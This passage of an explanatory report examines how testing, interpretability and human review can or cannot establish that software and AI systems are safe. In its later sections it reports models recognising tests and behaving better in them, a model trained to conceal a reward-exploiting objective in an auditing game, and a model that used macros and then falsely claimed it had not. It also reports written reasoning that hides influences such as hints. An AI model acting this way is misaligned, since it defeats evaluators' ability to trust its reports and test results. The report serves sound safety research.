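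(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability after *n* trials without a failure. A system with a higher failure probability would have less than one chance in twenty of passing all *n* trials. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

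A regulator who will accept at most one failure in 10,000 cases therefore needs 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure. The table below extends the calculation and adds the time needed at 100 trials a day, a rate that might suit a busy hospital department.

| Highest acceptable failure probability | Clean trials needed (95%) | Clean trials needed (99%) | Time for the 95% figure at 100 a day |
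|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 82 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 82,000 years |

These numbers apply only if no trial fails. If one trial fails, the 95 per cent limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the regulator needs about 47,000 trials to reach the same conclusion.

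Tests on this scale are possible for some safety systems. According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, engineers ran about 46,000 tests on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, but only after the regulator had licensed the software. The tests available for the licensing decision did not represent real demands on the system, so experts had to weigh them together with evidence about how the programmers had written and checked the code. They decided that the evidence supported a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, rather than the original target of one in 10,000. The plant's owners and regulator then looked again at the safety of the plant as a whole and found that one in 1,000 was enough.

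### One failure in a billion

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If its failure rate is constant, it will run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it first fails. Testing more copies at once shortens the expected wait in proportion, to 114,155 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli noted that such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

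These are average waiting times for a first failure, and one failure gives only a rough idea of the rate. Ruling out a higher failure rate with 95 per cent confidence would take longer. By the rule of three, it would require 30 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Testing can go faster for a system that receives inputs less often. A flight computer takes in ten or more inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight gives it at least 360,000 chances to fail. A system that takes one input a day has far fewer, and if each test lasts a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's method gives an expected test time of 1.32 years. At one input an hour, the expected time is 31.7 years. They doubted that many real systems would benefit, because a slower system usually does more computing for each input, so each test takes longer.

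Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a record without failures implies about future reliability. If a system has run for a period *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of surviving another period of the same length. One way to derive this is to assume that the failure rate is constant and that every possible rate is equally plausible before the test. The chance of surviving a further period *t* is then *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failing, a flight computer has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a ten-hour flight, but only a 50 per cent chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours. For the risk of failure on a ten-hour flight to be one in a billion, it would need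 to have run for about 10 billion hours without failing, the same figure that Butler and Finelli found.

People usually have evidence besides the test, such as the great care taken over an airliner's design. An engineer who already has good reason to expect few failures can claim more after a clean test, but the test itself may then contribute very little. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) recalls that the flying before an airliner's certification added almost nothing to confidence that it would meet the one-in-a-billion standard.

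Engineers may still be able to build systems this reliable. Littlewood points out that modern airliners' safety records in service have borne out the claims made for them beforehand. But equally competent engineers built the Ariane 5 rocket, and a software fault destroyed it on its first flight in 1996. It is hard to tell before a system flies whether it will be as reliable as claimed.

### Why the figures are optimistic

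The rule of three holds only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, and give an example of why a close match is not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The maintainers know the combination and never enter it during ordinary operation, so the operating records contain no failures of this kind. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see the software fail repeatedly, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the old ones.

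A system can also depend on conditions that nobody thinks of as inputs. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Tests with the signal present would have missed this dependence, no matter how many were run.

The trials must also be independent. If a developer generates 30,000 test questions by changing the names and numbers in 300 templates, a system that handles one version will probably handle the rest, and the test may provide little more evidence than 300 trials would. Software that keeps information in memory creates a similar problem. An operating system may run for months, and its response to one input can depend on all the earlier ones. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore count everything from start-up to shutdown as a single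 trial, so a log of 100 million hours may contain few trials.

The scoring also has to catch every failure. If it catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles, from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. Cheap computing has made this problem more important. Looking back at their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that engineers could now simulate far more tests than before. The number of tests was less of an obstacle, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulator was faithful and whether the program that marked the answers was right. For a medical diagnosis or a loan decision, the right answer may not be known for years, if ever.

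The system must also stay the same throughout testing. When programmers repair a fault that a test reveals, they may introduce a worse one. Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count from zero. Statisticians can instead extrapolate from the faults already repaired, but this does not save enough testing for very low failure rates. A company that updates its model every few weeks may never collect 30,000 trials without a failure on any one version.

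Finally, the system must behave the same way in tests as it does in use. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars programmed to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use, and the best did much better than chance, though not as well as people. That same year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that models were less likely to take covert actions when their written reasoning described the situation as a test.

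A test can be worth much less than it seems if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Of 30,000 trials without a failure, only 3,000 are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000, not one in 10,000. In practice, the testers do not know what share of the tests the model recognised, so they cannot make this correction. More tests of the same kind will not help. More realistic tests may, and so may a silent trial, in which the model handles live cases but nobody acts on its outputs.

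### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful practical example of these limits because one company now has a very long record. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

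Stronger claims would require much more driving. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a study would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and the same hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive that far. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before they put the cars on sale.

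Derek Jones, a software researcher on the same mailing list as Strigini, called the estimate that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years "just silly", because it assumed only a hundred cars. 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough to be allowed on the roads in large numbers. If a company already has 100,000 cars in traffic, the regulator has already allowed them, and the testing exposes the public to any danger from the cars.

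Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58, and about 180 with any injury, compared with about 1,020. These reductions, of 95 and 82 per cent, are far too large to be due to chance.

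An outside study had similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The rate was 4 per cent higher in Austin, but the sample there was small.

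The IIHS researchers had to score many crashes by hand because companies' crash reports were not directly comparable with those of human drivers. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report minor scrapes that drivers would not report to the police, and people fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers examined 736 crashes that several companies' vehicles had on public roads with the automation engaged, and judged that only 22 per cent were the kind a person would usually report. They thought the federal data were not good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless cars became widespread.

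Together, these records are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the city streets where they operate. They do not yet establish much about deaths, because at the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to only about three. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the company would be slightly short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's most lenient test requires to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it does not report them separately.

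The comparison also leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven too few miles, and includes no city with much snow. It combines many versions of the software because each version alone has driven too few miles. This is reasonable for judging how safe the fleet has been, but it doesn't show that the newest version is as safe as earlier ones. Waymo relies on a separate review before each release for that.

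Some dangerous behaviour hardly appears in crash statistics. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, for example, adds nothing to the crash count. The school district in Austin recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, once while a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo changed the software and said that every affected car had the new version by mid-November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator found that most of the violations had happened after that, and in November 2026 it began investigating whether the repair had worked. A system can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious fault in one uncommon situation, so a repair needs its own tests in that situation.

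### Conformal prediction

The methods so far give an upper limit on how often a system fails. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, instead replaces each answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. It can be used without knowing how the system works.

Suppose a hospital has an opaque model for diagnosing skin conditions, and 99 past diagnosed cases that the developers did not use in training. For each case, the hospital scores how badly the model rated the correct diagnosis, for example as one minus the probability the model assigned to that diagnosis. It uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that scores at or below the threshold.

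If the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones, the score of the correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the correct diagnosis. In general, with *n* past cases and an acceptable error rate α, the threshold is the score ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α) from the lowest, rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a very poor model, but the lists will be longer. A doctor who gets a list of eight diagnoses can see that the model has not narrowed them down to one.

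The guarantee fails if the new patients differ from the old ones, because their scores are no longer equally likely to fall at every rank. A new camera or a new disease could cause this. The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If the lists are right 95 per cent of the time for a group that makes up nine-tenths of patients, they could be right only 45 per cent of the time for everyone else and still reach 90 per cent overall.

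Doctors who act only on the short lists may be wrong much more than 10 per cent of the time, despite the 90 per cent guarantee. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 patients get a list with a single diagnosis, and the hospital treats them without further checks. The guarantee allows 100 errors among the 1,000 patients, and all of them could fall among these 200. The hospital would then be wrong about half of the patients it treated this way.

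Conformal prediction also needs large samples. With fewer than 1/α − 1 past cases, where α is the allowed error rate, the method has to list every possible answer. To promise no more than one error in 10,000 and still get a useful list, the hospital needs at least 9,999 past cases with reliable diagnoses. For one error in a million, it needs nearly a million.

### When testing alone is enough

Testing gives the firmest answer when a system has so few possible inputs that engineers can try them all. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test set-up at Britain's defence research laboratory that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2<sup>27</sup>, or about 134 million, possible inputs. With 32 cores, engineers could test every one in under four hours. They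 would still need a correct description of what the program should do and the right answers to compare with, but they would not have to extrapolate from a sample. This method is far out of reach for a neural network that takes photographs as input, because even a tiny image has more possible versions than any computer could list.

For other systems, testing alone is enough only when the cases are numerous and similar and people soon learn whether each output was right. One mistake should also do limited harm or leave time to correct it, so that a failure rate of one in 1,000, or perhaps one in 10,000, is acceptable. Sorting routine scans by urgency, with a radiologist still reading each one, could meet these conditions. So could flagging card payments for a customer to confirm. The owner also has to repeat the test whenever the system changes.

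An owner can also limit how many new cases a system handles before its record is reviewed. By the formula for clean periods, a system that has handled 30,000 cases without failure has about a 9 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next 3,000, and a 50 per cent chance in the next 30,000. A hospital that could cope with one failure might accept the first risk and review the system after those 3,000 cases. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that some systems could start work under a less demanding safety requirement, as long as everyone treated this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk and did not pretend that the tests had proved more than they had.

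Starting small does not help when the first failure could be a catastrophe. No feasible amount of closed-box testing can justify giving a system sole control of a reactor's shutdown or an airliner's flight surfaces, where even one failure in a million demands or hours may be too many. The same is true of a decision to launch weapons, because nobody can run thousands of realistic trials of one. Relying on a system for such decisions requires another kind of evidence, or protection that still works when the system fails.

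## Does looking inside a system reveal faults that testing misses?

Some faults do not lower a system's test score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", a label on some images that referred to the X-ray machine. Hospitals use portable machines mainly for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word helps to predict disease. The network would score well on test images from the same hospital, which are labelled the same way, but not at a hospital that labelled its images differently.

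External validation (testing a system on people, places or times it wasn't developed on) could expose this fault if the testers happened to choose the right hospital. Looking inside the system might expose it sooner. Engineers can do this by building a model simple enough to read, using a separate method to explain an opaque one, or studying an opaque model's internal workings directly.

### Models simple enough to read

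Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people making important decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. Interpretable models have a restricted form, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. She says that on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, blood pressure and previous arrests, neural networks and other complex models often do no better than simple ones once the data is properly prepared.

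Rudin's own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. But when the team could read a model, they found mistakes in the data and in their assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

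Another example comes from the courts. COMPAS is a commercial program that many US courts use in decisions about bail and parole. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the calculation secret. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
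- The person has more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this model and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

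Anyone who reads the list can see that it predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no earlier offences, which an accuracy figure would not reveal. They can also see that it leaves out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know. Long questionnaires also make errors more likely. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>) of containing at least one error.

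The comparison is good evidence against buying a secret formula but weaker evidence against using neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Arrests may also be so hard to predict that a more complex model would predict them little better than a simple one.

Rudin's argument is much less convincing for images and language. Unlike a person's age, the brightness of one pixel means nothing on its own, so a list of rules about pixels would be unreadable even if it worked. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can make parts of such a network interpretable without losing accuracy. Interpretable models lag further behind in language, where nobody has built a set of readable rules that translates or answers questions nearly as well as a large neural network.

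A court or bank considering an opaque score should therefore first find out how well a short list of rules would do. Rudin suggests requiring companies that sell opaque models to report this. But an institution that wants to automate reading scans or documents may have no interpretable model of similar accuracy.

### How a post-hoc explanation works

SHAP, a popular post-hoc explanation method, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value.

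Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant with large debts and a missed payment has a 60 per cent risk of default. In its simplest form, SHAP compares this person with a reference applicant who has neither problem and a risk of 10 per cent, then divides the 50-point difference between the debts and the missed payment. To do this, it runs the model on two invented applicants. The one with only the debts has an estimated risk of 20 per cent, and the one with only the missed payment has an estimated risk of 30 per cent. SHAP then adds the two problems to the reference applicant in both possible orders and averages the increase in risk from each.

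| Order | Points added by the debts | Points added by the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 10 | 40 |
| Missed payment first | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

In this explanation, the debts contributed 20 points and the missed payment 30. Twenty inputs would have more than two billion billion possible orders, so practical versions use samples or shortcuts. They also usually average over many reference applicants.

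These numbers correctly summarise the model, but they don't show how its estimate would change if the applicant paid off the debts. Suppose a second model estimates 30 per cent for debts alone, 40 per cent for a missed payment alone and 60 per cent for the two together. SHAP gives the same explanation for this model as for the first, 20 points for the debts and 30 for the missed payment. But if the applicant paid off the debts, the first model's estimate would fall to 30 per cent and the second's only to 40.

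Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to a single case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that matches the model near that case. Its inventors tried it on a network that distinguished huskies from wolves, which they had deliberately made faulty by training it on pictures of wolves in snow. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) write in *Machine learning in medicine* that the network seemed to perform perfectly until the explanation revealed that it was using snow in the background to identify wolves. They argue that accuracy figures alone would have hidden the fault. The example shows that an explanation can expose an obvious cue, but not how often it would find one that nobody had planted.

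Rudin objects to such methods mainly because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. An explanation may also match the model's outputs while using different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused the program of racial bias. Rudin replies that age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so race could have improved the journalists' formula even if COMPAS never used it. Rudin also argues that people cannot trust a model if they cannot trust its explanation. This goes too far, because a bad explanation does not change how often the model has been right.

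### Do explanations depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a common way of explaining how neural networks classify images. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the classification. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made new maps. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

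Two methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed. The maps from two others, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Maps from some other methods changed numerically but still looked convincing, with the outline of a bird visible after much of the network had become random. An edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network, produced similar pictures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise counts only two methods as fully passing.

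An explanation method can depend on the model and still fail to expose the model's faults. In 2022 Adebayo and another group of colleagues trained networks to rely on planted cues, then checked whether several kinds of explanation revealed those cues. The explanations worked poorly when the user did not already know what the cue was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to cues that the network was not using. A doctor looking for an unknown fault would have much the same problem.

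Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two criteria for explanations. Explanatory robustness requires different methods to give consistent explanations in comparable situations. But all the methods might agree and be wrong, so they first require explanation method robustness, which means that each method must give consistent explanations of related cases on its own. However, there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with. Consistency is a sensible requirement, but an edge detector is very consistent even though its output doesn't depend on the model being explained, so a method should also have to pass tests like Adebayo's.

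The best defence of post-hoc methods comes from their use in science. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that these explanations are approximations, and reports a proof that methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Oh argues that they can still suggest hypotheses about the world, which scientists then test by other means. The mathematicians who studied knots used their network in this way. A loan applicant or a patient needs to know whether the model is right about them, and usually has no independent way to test it. But a bank's engineers can use explanations as scientists do, by treating a suspicious one as a reason to run a new test on the model.

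### The search for a hidden objective

Some researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before producing words again. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares these to activity in a brain, which is also hard to decode. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. When that failed, they used sparse autoencoders to break activations into combinations, called features, that seemed to have clearer meanings. By 2025 many were disappointed. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, and different teams produced different maps of the same model.

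In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such tools could help people find a fault that a model was concealing. They gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in the automatic scoring used to train such models, and made it conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

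This is good evidence that auditors need more than the ability to ask questions. It is weaker evidence for looking inside the network, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and much of their success may have come from reading the data. Four teams are also too few to estimate how often each kind of access would succeed.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from one that anyone can download. Another AI system questioned it in hundreds of conversations and almost never got it to reveal its objective, even when the questioner had been given the objective. The researchers, who already knew what they were looking for, found one feature inside the network that was active when the model exploited a scoring flaw, for example by adding film recommendations that nobody wanted.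 That feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers were unsure whether finding it would have helped an audit team.

### Turning activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model under study learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The description therefore has to carry information about the activation, but training doesn't directly reward it for being true.

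The tool has helped to explain a fault that testing had already revealed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations kept mentioning the user's supposed native language well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found questions translated into English alongside answers left in the original language.

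In another case, developers told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a programming task without macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one and added a line saying it had not. Descriptions of its internal activations referred to misleading a grader, but nothing it wrote mentioned a grader.

The tool also gives testers a rough idea of how often a model recognises a test. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts the rate at 26 per cent of transcripts from a coding benchmark and under 1 per cent of real conversations. Nobody can verify these figures, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the measured rate fell when they made the tests more realistic, as it should if the tool works. Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about how a test works obeyed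 warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, one might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. General themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur at several points in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they check by other methods. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, converted the edited description back into activations and fed these to the model as it wrote a poem. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

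### Where the research stands

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had turned to work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating activations into text, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in priorities a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025).

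Some researchers are more hopeful. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in one large language model have a single main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work important but denies that it comes close to solving interpretability. Even if the estimate is right, knowing what each neuron does would not be enough to predict how they behave together.

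Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so looking inside is not always the best way to catch a known problem. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget dangerous information about hacking, and found that most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A closed-box test would show only that the model no longer answered the questions correctly, which a developer could easily take to mean that the knowledge was gone.

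### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is much easier to read than activations, but it may leave out what actually influenced the answer. To measure how often this happens, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions in 2025 with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

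Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a more extreme case with Claude Opus 4.6. It always gave an odd number when they asked for a random one, but when they added a note to its instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The behaviour depended on the exact wording, so this does not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

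Models' written reasoning may be getting less informative about how they solve problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Training can also make the written record less complete, as Google reported in October 2026 after it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning.

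Written reasoning is still worth reading. If a model writes that it plans to deceive a user, an investigator has good reason to stop it and find out more. The investigator learns much less from reasoning that looks harmless.

### How much a clean inspection is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden fault, and an inspection finds 15 per cent of these faults and never raises a false alarm. It catches 15 faulty models and passes 985, of which 85 are faulty. A model that passes has an 8.6 per cent chance of being faulty, compared with 10 per cent before the inspection. If the inspection caught 95 per cent of the faults, the chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

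The lower detection rate is close to one that researchers have measured. According to Dubach, automated auditors equipped with Anthropic's tool for describing activations won an auditing game 12 to 15 per cent of the time, four or five times the success rate of the alternatives. At 15 per cent, ten independent attempts would find the fault about 80 per cent of the time, but attempts that use the same tool probably miss the same things. Researchers also plant the fault in such games, and nobody knows the detection rate for faults that arise by accident.

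Inspection is therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. It can direct testers to cases they would not have tried, such as photos of wolves without snow or X-rays without the word "portable". It can also find the cause of a failure, so engineers know what to repair. A readable version of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk let doctors find the error before it harmed anyone.

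A model as small as the three rules for predicting arrest lets a reader work out exactly what it will do with every possible input. Finding out how often its predictions are right still requires data. No current method of inspecting a large neural network shows what it will do with every input, and none yields a failure rate that a regulator could use in place of thousands of failure-free trials.

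## Can a human reviewer or an independent check catch the errors?

Neither testing nor inspection can rule out every serious fault in a large neural network. An institution can still try to catch each error before it does harm, usually by having a person review the system's outputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. The alternative is to check the output by a method that doesn't depend on the system. For example, when a program factorises a number, anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors.

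### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and an AI system each did alone and how well they did together. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

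The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people did better (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

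Reviewers tended to lower accuracy when the system was more accurate than the staff, which is a problem for a hospital or bank that buys a system for that reason. A reviewer who adds several small mistakes may still be worth having if they prevent a fatal one, but accuracy measures usually count all errors equally. An experiment with a few dozen cases per person can hardly measure this benefit.

Newer studies have similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, found that people with AI still did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which doctors with access to a language model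 scored 76 per cent on written cases and doctors without it scored 74. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026), the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They reanalysed all 74 papers in the original review. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out whether each answer was right. When people saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of either alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), although the interval ran from −0.18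 to 0.48.

Only 24 effect sizes came from studies with both, and no study randomly varied whether people got feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Feedback plausibly helps, since people can't learn when a system goes wrong without finding out that it did. But for many of the most important decisions, such as whether a scan shows cancer, people get little prompt feedback.

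### Automation bias

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias leads people to act on bad advice and overlook problems the system did not flag. Human-factors researchers first described it in aviation, where flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid.

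*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

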